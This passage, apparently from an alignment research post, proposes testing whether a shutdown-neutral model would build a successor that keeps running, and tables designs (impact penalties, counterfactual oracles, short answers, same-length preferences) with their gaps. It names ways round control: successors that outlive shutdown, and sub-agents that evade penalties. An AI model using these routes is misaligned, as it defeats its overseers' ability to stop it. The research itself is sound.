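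None of these tests gave a model the chance to build a successor. A suitable test would offer the model a program that improved the score at every shutdown time and kept running after the model shut down, and a version that needed slightly more resources but stopped with the model. The theory predicts that a neutral model would choose the program that kept running, because it needed fewer resources.

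### How the designs compare

| Design | Condition it removes | Cost | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty in every world | Some outcomes don't count | Alice won't save the Earth | Sub-agents can get around penalties based on the agent's own abilities |
| Counterfactual oracle | The agent can build a detector that works where the score counts | Answers ignore their own effects, and people must be able to check them | Other oracles, later questions and unscored parts of an answer |
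| Short list of answers | The agent can build a detector at all | Only questions with short answers | Several short answers can combine into a harmful one |
| Same-length preferences | Outcomes after a button press don't count | The agent ignores the benefits of a longer run | Successors that help at every length and don't stop |
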